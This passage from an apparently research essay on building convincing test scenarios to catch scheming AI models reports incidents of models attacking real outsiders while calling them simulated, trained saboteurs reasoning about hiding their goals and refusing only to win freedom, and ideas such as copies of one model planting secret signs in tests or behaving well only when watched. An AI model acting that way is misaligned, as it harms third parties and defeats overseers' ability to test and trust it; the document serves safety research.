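Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three, ranked the fakes above real transcripts more often than not. Opus 4.7 was almost never fooled by an equally capable auditor. With Sonnet 4.6 as the target, ordinary audits by Opus 4.7 won 12% of comparisons, and those by Sonnet 4.6 won 10%. The two experiments used slightly different sets of scenarios, but these results don't suggest that the stronger auditor was much more convincing.

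A smaller experiment is more informative about the generator, because it held the target and judge fixed and changed only the auditor. It used Opus 4.7 as the target and the 50 ordinary coding jobs as tasks. In standard Petri audits, the win rate was 9% with GPT-5.4 as the auditor, 15% with Sonnet 4.6, 22% with Opus 4.7 and 17% with Opus 4.8. Each figure comes from 100 judgments, so the differences among the three Claude auditors could easily be chance.

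Small differences in win rate are also hard to interpret, because the measure isn't always consistent. Averaged over five versions of this experiment, Opus 4.7 chose DISH transcripts over ordinary Petri ones in 59.2% of direct comparisons. But against real transcripts, DISH won slightly less often than Petri (13.6% versus 15.8%).

These results support premise 3's claim that faking a situation is harder than spotting a fake, but not the inference that the generator must therefore be as capable as the target. An equally capable auditor lost nearly every time without help, and the methods that clearly improved its chances were critique from the target and, for some targets, a real harness. None of the experiments used an auditor far more capable than a leading target, so they don't show how much that would help.

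### A target that recognises the simulation

AISI's testers had the most trouble with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 as the auditor. They gave Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises in which it could attack people and software projects outside the exercise. Astra noticed errors in early versions of the simulation, so the team made several repairs.

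Some of the repairs required very little intelligence. A language model making up a file's hash will probably get it wrong, and the target can check it, so the team gave the auditor a simple tool to help with such details. They also told the auditor to watch for complaints from the target and replace the faulty output, warned it about its common mistakes, and gave it more turns to correct them.

Astra still found real errors, including a bug in a simulated web page, but it also reported errors that didn't exist. It decided one hash was fake because it had 63 characters instead of 64, but the researchers counted 64. Within a single run, it often described the same people as real at one point and simulated at another. It sometimes gave the simulation as its reason for attacking, but it also attacked people it had earlier described as probably real.

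*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a later AISI study, compared eight models on 100 scenarios of this kind, again with Opus 5 as the auditor. Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did so in 24%, and each of the others did so in under 10%. The researchers left Astra out of their main analysis of one real incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the conclusions.

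Järviniemi and colleagues describe how a model's suspicions can distort a test in either direction. It may attack more readily than it would in real use if it thinks the people it is attacking are simulated, or behave better than usual if it thinks someone is testing its values. In these scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted the most serious kind of attack in 60% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to recognise a test of their values, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement is real.

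### Real people that a model called simulated

The incident behind that study took place in July 2026. During an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test, and its reasoning described them as simulated.

To find out why, Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, with a simulator in place of the internet. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the main person under attack was real and had no part in the exercise. When given about four of these and asked directly, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in all 25 runs that included all 16. In another 25 runs, the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked in three.

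The model's arguments that the person was simulated were often bad. It treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake world, although Anthropic had released the model in June 2026. In a few answers, it took agreement between independent sources as a sign of a very good simulation. A target that reasons this way would reject even a real situation, so no generator could convince it. All the clearly invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that let the model continue its task, which is why the researchers suspect motivated reasoning.

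Under Premise 3, a careful target needs to find only one mistake to recognise a staged situation. But a target that also judges real situations to be staged isn't very good at telling them apart. It may be easier to test, because it treats real situations much as it treats staged ones. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model states that it is in a simulation. They note that OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real use.

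This doesn't help much with a careful schemer. Mythos 5 seems to have been trying to complete its assigned task, and its beliefs about the situation made little difference to what it did. A schemer with a long-term plan would have a strong reason to judge correctly whether the situation was real.

### The cost of using the real world

Testers could avoid many of these problems by connecting the target to the real internet, which doesn't need to be faked. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in the July test. This resulted in an attack on outsiders, which staged situations are supposed to prevent.

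Anthropic had similar incidents by accident. In July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It later found a fourth. In each case, the instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but someone had configured the test environment wrongly.

Anthropic first said that the models had believed they were in a simulation, but withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment published in September. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The researchers also re-ran parts of the incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk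 of harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded it was inside a copy of the entire internet. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped, though in most re-runs it carried on.

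A real connection puts outsiders at risk, and the target may still not believe the situation is real. Testers can't use one to offer the target a real chance to escape.

Simulated versions are safer, but they again leave it uncertain whether a model would act the same way in real use. In Anthropic's re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% means for real use.

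### Making the real world easier to fake

In 2016, Christiano suggested making the generator's task easier by blurring or summarising what the target sees in deployment. Suppose a filter f turns each situation x into a shorter description f(x), and the target sees only the description. A staged situation x′ then has to match a real situation x only after filtering, so that f(x′) = f(x). For example, an office assistant that reads a two-line summary of each email can't check the sender's writing style or the technical details in the header, so the generator doesn't have to fake them.

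The filter has to run in real use as well as in tests. Otherwise, the target would be able to tell from raw emails that it was no longer being tested. Filtering makes the target less useful. A coding assistant, for example, needs the exact code. The person or system that writes the summaries also has to be reliable, and a summary could leave out the detail that would have made targets with different goals act differently. The method is most attractive when the target can do its job with limited information.

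A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so during long tasks the software running some AI agents periodically replaces the record of their work with a summary. The AISI teams used this by starting their targets partway through a task, with an invented summary of the work so far. One summary described more than 19 hours of failed attempts that had never taken place. The auditor only had to write a few pages instead of simulating every step. Astra still often recognised the simulation, because the auditor had to invent everything that happened after the summary.

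Testers can also reuse records of real activity. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe one method that replays a real session and adds a test request at the end. Another takes the opening of a real conversation, with identifying details removed, and has a new model write the next reply. Models tested this second way express suspicion about as often as they do in real use. Neither method requires a very capable generator, because real people and computers produced most of the material. But ordinary records contain few chances to seize power, and a tester who adds one has to fake that part.

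### Reducing suspicion from the inside

If testers can change the target's internal activity, they may be able to make it less suspicious without improving the fake. They first record the model's activations during tests and during ordinary conversations. From the difference they calculate a direction c that is associated with being tested. They then *steer* the model by changing an activation a to

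a + αc

where α sets the strength of the change. A negative α should push the model away from treating the situation as a test.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) is an early study of this approach. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies it to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and uses GPT-5.4 to judge how openly the steered models write about being tested.

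Steering needs access to the target's internals, but not a generator as capable as the target. It would therefore get around premise 3 directly if it changed what the target treats as true, but it might only stop the target from mentioning its suspicion. The direction c could also represent something else that differs between the two sets of text. For example, published tests tend to consist of short, self-contained questions, so subtracting c might only make the target treat its input as less like a quiz.

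Steering can also change the behaviour that testers want to measure. In AuditBench, the investigator was less successful with an internal adjustment meant to make the target honest than with chat alone. A steered model that takes an opportunity may be acting as it would if it believed the opportunity was real, or the steering may have damaged its judgement.

Testers could use two practice models to check whether steering removes a model's suspicion that it is being tested without itself causing bad behaviour. They would train one model to misbehave only when it has good evidence that it is in real use, and the other to behave well everywhere, then steer both in the same staged situation. If only the first misbehaved, that would be good evidence that steering had worked as intended.

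## Can scalable oversight supply a capable generator that is safe to use?

AI auditors rarely fool the most capable targets, so some targets may need a generator about as capable as they are. According to premise 4, that generator would be dangerous for the same reasons as the target. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to avoid a choice between a weak overseer and a dangerous one. People supervise a system more capable than themselves with help from AI, arranged so that they don't have to trust any single answer.

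### Building the overseer out of the target

*Amplification* makes a stronger overseer by combining many calls to a model. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger mostly considers a simple version, in which a person can consult the model while answering a question. Suppose the question is whether a target would do harm if a hospital let it order drugs for the pharmacy. The person could ask one copy of the target what somebody could do with the stock, ask another which orders the pharmacists would overlook, and ask a third what would convince the target that nobody was checking. The person then compares and combines the answers. With enough questions and time, the person and the copies together should be more capable than the target alone.

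In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary that proposes situations works by calling the target model itself. Each time training changes the target, the updated model becomes the basis of a new overseer, and the cycle repeats.

Premise 2 concerns weaker minds, so it doesn't apply to this overseer, which should know every condition that the target knows. But a system can use knowledge that it can't put into words, much as people recognise faces they couldn't describe. Hubinger goes further, and wants the overseer's tools for examining M's internals to be good enough that the overseer knows more about M than M does.

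The overseer can reject a target model, M, without finding a situation in which M behaves badly. Hubinger wants the overseer to be doubtful by default and to approve M only if it understands M's workings well enough to be confident that it would have noticed a problem. A target that nobody can understand therefore fails. Developers must find a model that is both useful and transparent enough to pass, which Hubinger considers the most critical condition in the scheme.

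### When the overseer shares the fault

If M is a schemer, the copies of M inside the overseer are probably schemers too. If they were asked what would convince the target that nobody was checking, they would have a strong reason to suggest something that wouldn't work. Hubinger calls this the recursion problem, and it is premise 4 in a different form.

Hubinger answers that the procedure only has to work on the models training produces, not on every possible model, and that training starts with one too simple to scheme. People take part in the oversight, especially early on, and the overseer uses an older version of the model that they already trust.

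Suppose a model needs at least *k* further steps of training before it can fool an overseer built from an earlier version of itself. It might acquire a bad goal much sooner than that, but the overseer will catch it as long as developers check more often than every *k* steps. For example, suppose they approved the version at step 10,000 and find a bad goal at step 11,024. They test the version halfway between, at step 10,512. If that version has the bad goal, they search the earlier half next, and otherwise the later half. Ten such tests identify the step at which the goal appeared, provided that it didn't come and go. The developers then return to the version just before that step and train differently from there.

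Nobody knows how large *k* is, or whether it stays the same as models improve. A model that suddenly got much better at deception could become undetectable between two checks. Using an older version also gives up part of amplification's appeal, because the version from step 10,000 doesn't know what the target learned afterwards. If the new trigger depends on something the target learned at step 10,800, the trusted overseer may be no better at guessing the trigger than any other weaker generator. Shortening the interval reduces this difference, but a more recent version is also more likely to share the fault.

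Amplification might even create the problem the test is meant to detect. Hubinger discusses models that are harmless only because they haven't thought for long enough, as in Bostrom's story of the AI that eventually thinks of electrodes. An amplified overseer does much more thinking than one copy of the target, so it might reach the bad conclusion first. That would be very useful if people were reading its intermediate answers, but otherwise they would have put a newly dangerous system in charge of the test.

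### Testing one generation at a time

The same idea works across generations of models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a plan in which many copies of Agent N work with people to study Agent N+1 before its release. They write test environments, search for bad behaviour and build practice models to estimate the probability that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. If the estimate is good enough, Agent N+1 goes into use and helps to assess Agent N+2. People need independent evidence about Agent 0, since there is no earlier agent to help assess it.

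*Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* finds versions of this plan in the published plans of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several individual researchers, though it doubts that companies will commit the resources. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that each generation of AI would face a manageable problem, because it only has to produce a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust. An AI system might also interpret another AI system more easily than a person could, if the two systems represent things in similar ways.

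Tom Davidson, who writes about how AI systems might take over, argues that testers have more time than the systems they test. A model can think at great length about how to design tests and safeguards, while its successor has to get past them at the first attempt and would need to be much more intelligent than the model that designed them. Similarly, an accountant of ordinary ability can design controls that catch a brilliant embezzler, because the accountant had months to think and the embezzler can't practise. Davidson also points out that a weak schemer may behave well to avoid being caught, and that people could meanwhile use its work to build better tests for the next generation.

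The argument from time is persuasive for a target that sees the tests only once. It is weaker if the target's training data describes similar tests, or if developers train the target on earlier failures. A schemer might also do good work only where people can check it, and the quality of a set of tests is hard to check.

*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects that this plan relies on a kind of system nobody has ever used for such work to solve a problem that developers don't expect to solve themselves. A chain of generations could also reach a model that can build its successor but not test it. Developers can measure whether the successor is more capable by giving it harder problems, but they have no comparably direct measure of whether it is safe.

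### How errors build up without a schemer

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent sabotages anything. Much of the work consists of judgements with no clear right answer, such as how far a result from a staged office applies to a real one. People often get these judgements wrong, so an agent trained on their approval learns to produce work that looks right to them. Its remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

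Some of those mistakes will be ones no human tester would make, so reviewers won't look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the target can read the name. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from very slight clues, so a test may contain similar leaks that reviewers wouldn't see even if they looked.

Combining test results is another source of error. Suppose ten tests would each catch a schemer half the time. If their failures are independent, a schemer passes all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If all ten have the same blind spot, it passes them half the time. Assuming independence in that case would make the combined estimate wrong by a factor of about 500, even if each test were sound on its own. Tests written by copies of one model are likely to be closer to this case than they appear, because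 the copies share the same training and habits.

The errors then carry over from one handover to the next. If each of ten handovers has an independent 95% chance of being sound, all ten are sound only about 60% of the time. In most sciences, somebody eventually notices a mistake because later experiments fail, but a mistake in this chain may be discovered only after developers have deployed a dangerous model. By then, that model may be writing the tests for the next one.

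### Four games between a guard and an escape artist

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how small the steps between generations should be. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to subvert that oversight.

They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

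p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so a player who is 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. Each model also had a general rating, taken from a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Engels and colleagues measured how skill at each role in each game rises with general ability. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseer started 400 general points below the system it had to oversee and used the best number of intermediate steps.

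| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a secret killer among the players by talking to them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. None of these estimates would be good enough for someone relying on a single chain of oversight.

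In the multi-step version, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer but require more contests. The table below applies Engels and colleagues' formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that each point of general ability adds a point of skill on both sides.

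| Number of steps | Success if the game is even for equally able players | Success if it favours the overseer by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Dividing the capability gap into smaller steps helps only when overseeing is easier than escaping for players of equal ability, and even then too many steps do harm. If neither side has the advantage at equal ability, smaller steps make oversight less reliable. Making each model only slightly stronger than the last is therefore not enough to make a chain safe, and developers also need a task on which the overseer has the advantage.

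In three of the four games, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did. In Mafia, detection improved faster than deception. In Debate and Wargames, more capable Guards performed better, while more capable Houdinis were hardly any better at their role. In Backdoor Code, Houdinis gained more than Guards, but they did so because more of their hidden faults worked. A Guard was no more likely to overlook a working fault from a strong model than one from a weak model.

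None of the games involves writing a test situation. In that task the roles partly reverse, because a generator staging a fake escape route has to deceive the target, and the target has to detect the deception. If detection improves faster than deception, as it did in Mafia, targets will improve at spotting fakes faster than equally able generators improve at making them. The low win rates that Ahlqvist and colleagues found for audits of the strongest models are consistent with this. But unlike a Guard, which fails if it loses one game, a tester can run a thousand scenarios and may need only one to work.

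There are other reasons to be cautious about the percentages. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for chains of steps, so they didn't see how a mistake at one step might affect the next. The Houdinis were ordinary models following an instruction to misbehave, and the experiments used models available in early 2025.

### Failures that the generator reports

Testers can check some of a generator's work without trusting the generator. If it produces a scenario and predicts that the target will steal a password in it, they can run the scenario and see whether the target does, whatever the generator's motives. An untrusted generator is therefore still useful when it reports a failure by the target.

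Testers still have to interpret the results, because a dishonest generator could make an innocent target look bad by writing a scenario so confusing that almost any model would misbehave. To guard against this, they can run the same scenario on a comparison model they already understand. They can also vary the scenario. In exchanges collected in *All of Tom Davidson's Comments + Replies*, Davidson suggests starting with one in which an AI does something egregious, then changing small facts to map out where the behaviour remains likely. If the AI is scheming systematically, the behaviour should survive changes to unrelated details and appear in many different settings.

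Other participants weren't convinced. Ryan Greenblatt replied that the new scenarios might be small variations on a single case, which wouldn't count as independent evidence. Another reply was that an AI playing a villain would also behave badly in many settings, and that a careful schemer might act only at random to be harder to catch. These critics disputed only the explanation of the behaviour. "Schemer" and "actor playing a schemer" are again two goal hypotheses, and testers can start from the reported failure when looking for a situation in which the two would behave differently. They could, for example, remove everything that makes the scenario read like a thriller but keep the opportunity to misbehave.

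### Cases that it keeps back

A generator that reports nothing is much harder to check, because testers get the same list whether it searched honestly and found nothing or found the one scenario that matters and left it out. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that human auditors with full records of a project could barely tell sabotaged safety research from honest work, and that the best AI models did only somewhat better. The human expert who sabotaged the research had to leave a record of the experiments, whereas a generator that thinks of a scenario and never writes it down may leave nothing to audit.

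Testers can roughly estimate how well the generator searches by hiding known faults in practice targets. If it finds 18 of 20 hidden faults, it probably also finds most real faults of a similar kind, unless it can tell which targets are for practice. A scheming generator that could tell would report all 20 and report nothing about the real target. Testers therefore have to make the practice targets realistic enough to fool the generator, which is the same problem they had in making test situations for the target.

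Souly and colleagues looked for this disposition directly. They asked models to help with safety research inside a simulated AI company, in some scenarios under threat of replacement, and compared this with ordinary research, such as work on mathematics or software tools. Good work on the ordinary projects but poor work on the safety projects would have been a reason to suspect sabotage. They found no confirmed sabotage, which is mildly reassuring about current models as generators, though less so because the models usually recognised the tests.

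Using several generators helps because a case stays hidden only if every generator that thinks of it withholds it. The testers don't need to know which generators are honest. With several untrusted judges, by contrast, they would have to weigh the verdicts against each other. Using several generators works best when the models come from different developers, because copies of one scheming model might all withhold the same cases without communicating.

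### Signs that only the target would notice

A dishonest generator can also ruin the test while doing all the work it was asked to do. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence that models aren't scheming* warns that a model writing its own test inputs may deliberately include signs that they are tests. The target would notice these signs and behave well, and the testers would think it had passed a realistic and demanding test.

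If the generator and the target were copies of the same model, they wouldn't need to agree on a sign in advance. Each could work out which sign it would choose in the other's place. Two people who have to meet in a strange city without arranging where will often both go to the main station, and two copies of one model should be far better at this. The sign could be as innocuous as a company's founding year or a slightly unusual order of names in an email.

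Redwood Research concludes that testers may have to use other models instead, and these may well be weaker. This is a problem for amplification, because the overseer's great advantage was that it came from the target and knew what the target knew, and the same closeness makes it easy for the two to exchange secret signals. The problem also affects critique refinement, in which a copy of the target judges how realistic each draft is.

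Testers can keep some of the benefit of using a copy of the target to write scenarios. A weaker trusted model can rewrite the scenario, which would destroy any planted sign that depended on phrasing, though not one that depended on the facts. Testers can also have the copy supply only the idea, such as which opportunity would tempt the target, and have other models or people invent the names, dates and documents. Or they can stage the same opportunity twice, once as the copy wrote it and once as an unrelated model did. If the target behaves well in the copy's version and badly in the other, a planted sign is one possible explanation. All of these measures introduce mistakes. For example, a weaker model's rewriting may make the scenario look more like a fake.

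### A generator that can only write

Premise 4 is weaker for a generator that writes its scenarios on a sealed computer, especially if testers also give it no tools and no memory between jobs. The auditor in a Petri audit already works mostly this way, since it never carries out the target's actions.

That removes most of the ways in which a bad goal could lead to harm. Without an outside connection, such a generator can't steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) or take money from accounts. The text it writes could still do harm through at least two kinds of reader. People might read a scenario and be manipulated by it. The target will certainly read it, so the generator could use it to pass on advice, for instance on how to behave in the other tests, as well as signs. Testers can limit the harm to people by reading only the scenarios that produced bad behaviour. The target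 has to read each scenario in order to respond, but testers can delete that copy of the target afterwards.

Some texts would be dangerous no matter who had them. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI* proposes training an AI to persuade people of falsehoods, studying the techniques it discovers and training a second AI to detect them. Developers would deploy the detector and keep the persuader to themselves. OpenAI does something similar with GPT-Red, an adversary it trained at very large scale alongside the models it attacks. It keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it deploys, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026). A commenter on the persuasion proposal objected that if it worked, its operators would have a set of reliable techniques for deceiving others, and might do best to destroy the results.

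The objection is weaker against most goal tests, because an escape route in a staged scenario only has to look as if it would work, whereas research on persuasion needs techniques that work on real people. For example, the scenario can include a password for a computer that doesn't exist. The scenario itself becomes dangerous if the target would only be convinced by something real, such as an actual flaw in widely used software. Testers would then need to protect the scenario as carefully as the generator.

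A more restrictive design limits what the generator can express. Suppose it fills in a form with 20 questions about the scenario, each with eight possible answers, and a trusted model writes the scenario from the form. The form carries 60 bits of information, about as much as seven typed characters. That leaves no room to manipulate a reader and very little for advice to the target, though the generator could still plant a single sign. But people have to write the 160 possible answers, so the generator can only combine ideas they have already had.

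Hubinger suggests restricting what the adversary learns instead of what it writes. The adversary could be a separate system trained only to prove theorems about when the target would misbehave, with too little information about the world to become good at deception. A simple program can check a proof, so nobody would have to trust the adversary to accept its results. However, a theorem prover couldn't invent a realistic test situation, such as a believable office, and nobody can yet state "the target would betray its users" as a theorem about a large neural network.

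## What do people and AI systems find by working together?

Developers already split the generator's work between people and AI systems, although the four-premise argument assumes that the generator is a single system. People usually choose the goal hypotheses, outline the scenario and decide what would count as a bad result. AI systems fill in the details, run hundreds of versions and keep going long after a person would get bored. A team like this might be able to test a target that none of its members could test alone.

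The invented numbers below show how that could happen. Suppose a test works only if somebody thinks of the right goal, makes the situation convincing and interprets the result correctly. Each percentage is the chance of doing one of these jobs well, and multiplying them gives the chance of doing all three well.

| | Right goal | Convincing situation | Correct interpretation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
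| Person alone | 60% | 10% | 80% | 4.8% |
| AI system alone | 20% | 50% | 30% | 3% |
| Team | 60% | 50% | 80% | 24% |

The team gives each job to whichever member does it better and succeeds five times as often as the person. But if the target becomes so good at spotting fakes that neither member can make a situation convincing more than 2% of the time, the team's chance of success falls to about 1%, however good the person is at the other two jobs. The calculation also leaves out handover mistakes, such as an AI system making a scenario more realistic by removing the conflict that a person wanted to test.

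### Finding failures faster

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, measured how much an AI tool helps people find a model's failures. They tested a filter for a story-writing model. The story-writing model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the filter was supposed to reject any fourth sentence that introduced a physical injury. The filter was a language model with 304 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

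The researchers hired contractors to write passages in which somebody got hurt but which the filter rated as safe. The contractors used a tool that let them check the filter's score as they edited and highlighted the words that most affected it. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool listed plausible replacements, starting with the one that would lower the score most. The tool searched for replacements that would lower the score, while the contractor made sure that the passage still contained an injury.

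| Average time to find a failure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original filter | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Filter after adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tool saved the contractors 35% to 41% of their time. With the tool, they could still break the filter after adversarial training, but it took them 26 minutes instead of 13.

Many of the failures the contractors found were borderline. The researchers had told them to push the score as low as possible while keeping the injury, and faint injuries are the easiest to hide. In the worst of ten examples sampled from attacks on the final filter, a dead woman sees her father smiling at her in the afterlife, which only implies that he has died too. When the researchers used the tool themselves, they produced passages with direct injuries, partly because they searched differently. So the quality of the results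 depended on who used the tool and what they were trying to achieve.

AI systems working alone did less well. Ziegler and colleagues tried and failed to train a language model to attack the filter. They had more success using GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to paraphrase failures that people had already found. Their training data contained 1,492 examples written by hand and 12,514 paraphrases. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview from 2022, Ziegler explains that people can check a passage for injuries much faster than they can write one. This is a good reason to have machines write passages for people to check, though a paraphrase rarely adds a new idea.

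The team later said its first announcement of the project had been too positive. Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" in the interview, because the researchers had hoped for a far more reliable filter. Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where every version of the filter missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in the test set.

For goal tests, the main limitation is that the contractors understood stories much better than the filter, which failed because it missed some injuries that they recognised. Ziegler and colleagues therefore showed that a tool can help capable testers work faster, but not that a team of weaker testers can outwit a stronger target.

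### Interpreting what the machine has found

A team looking for a hidden goal has to interpret evidence as well as produce it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues proposed a game for measuring how well auditors do this. One group trains a model to have a goal and conceal it, and the auditors try to work out what the goal is.

Human research teams played the game first. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers then had AI investigators play it on their own. The investigators could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools to examine its internal activity. A single investigator found the goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its first ideas, so the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

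The tools for searching the training data and looking inside the model were key to winning the game. They let an auditor form a hypothesis about the goal without first generating a situation that reveals it, so the game is a better test of discovering goals than of generating situations.

The 42% is also hard to compare with human performance, because auditors vary in skill and recruiting enough experts for a reliable average is almost impossible. The researchers had also used this game while developing the investigator, so the result may be better than it would be on a new model.

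Two other AI agents from the same project divided the work with people differently. A researcher gave one agent a behaviour to look for, and it designed and ran a test. In 88% of runs, the test could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The other agent, which had no particular behaviour to look for, held hundreds of conversations with a model at once and discovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It also produced many transcripts that were only potentially worrying, and a person had to review them.

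That review can make a large difference. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. Petri, the automated auditor, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly, whereas Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only the most flagrant saboteur.

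Petri had found the evidence against the other two. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage. But the harmless versions also behaved erratically, and the incriminating cases got lost when Petri combined thousands of results. Bowman recovered them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying or bizarre behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues saw a similar weakness in AuditBench, where the AI investigator often had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion.

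So Bowman interpreted situations that a machine had already produced. This may not always need a person, because a better way of combining Petri's results might have caught the same saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues note that Petri would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released version of Sonnet 4.5.

One transcript shows how much the audit depended on the saboteurs writing down their aims. An employee in the scenario demanded that the model release another AI system without permission. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, that this might be a test, and that refusing could win it more freedom for later sabotage. It then refused. A loyal model would have refused too, so only the written reasoning distinguished the saboteur from a loyal model. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs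 to hide their aims, and a schemer that kept such thoughts out of its reasoning would have passed.

Bowman and Petri also missed an easy test during the game. When somebody gave one saboteur the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," it completed the sentence with a plan to insert vulnerabilities into Anthropic's systems. A generator less capable than the target could come up with those five words.

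### People's idea of a realistic scenario

People can also review scenarios before the target sees them. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 leading models from nine developers on 904 scenarios. They wrote some scenarios by hand and generated others with Petri or Bloom, an open-source tool for building behavioural tests. People checked every machine-written scenario for realism, difficulty and whether it tested the intended behaviour.

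A hundred people with specialist AI experience then rated a sample of 100 scenarios, with five ratings for each. "Overall realism" averaged 4.10 out of 5. This overstates realism, because it includes ratings that an absurd scenario could do well on: how clear the user's intention was, how important the situation was and how well the scenario tested the behaviour. Plausibility alone averaged 3.86, and naturalness 3.91. Petrova and Burden attribute the lower plausibility score to scenarios that they deliberately made adversarial.

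These human ratings don't show whether the target would believe the scenarios. People judge whether the events could happen, but a model may notice that the user's messages read like another model's writing. GPT-5.5, for example, almost never judged Ahlqvist and colleagues' ordinary audits more realistic than real transcripts. Nobody has compared human and model judgments of the same scenarios.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest pass rate, 90.0%, but Anthropic found that it tended to speculate about whether it was being tested. Across 19 of the models, scores also correlated with general capability, at 0.72. More capable models may behave better, or they may be better at recognising a test, and people's ratings of realism can't distinguish these explanations.

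People also helped check the grading done by Claude Opus 4.5. On 50 scenarios, its scores correlated with those of human raters at 0.84, but it agreed with the raters much less on which of the listed faults had occurred. That may not matter for ranking models, but a tester choosing between two hypotheses about the target's goals needs to know what it did wrong as well as how bad it was.

### Is a team better than a machine alone?

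One large comparison suggests that adding people can make results worse. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people to solve 30 security puzzles on a public website. The aim of each puzzle was to make a language model do something it was supposed to resist, such as revealing a secret. Some users typed their attacks by hand, some used automated programs, and others did both.

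| What the researchers measured | People alone | Automation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security puzzles solved (Mulla and colleagues) | 47.6% | 76.9% | 63.1% |
| Saboteurs identified (Treutlein and colleagues) | Not tested | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Time to break the original filter (Ziegler and colleagues) | 20 minutes | Attempt to train an AI attacker failed | 13 minutes |

Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automated searching, but their figures don't show whether the combination works better or worse than either method alone, because users chose their own methods. Somebody who can write an attack program probably knows more about security than the average user. People who tried both methods may have done so because they had already failed with one. The researchers also had to infer who was using automation, mainly from the number, timing and content of the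 messages.

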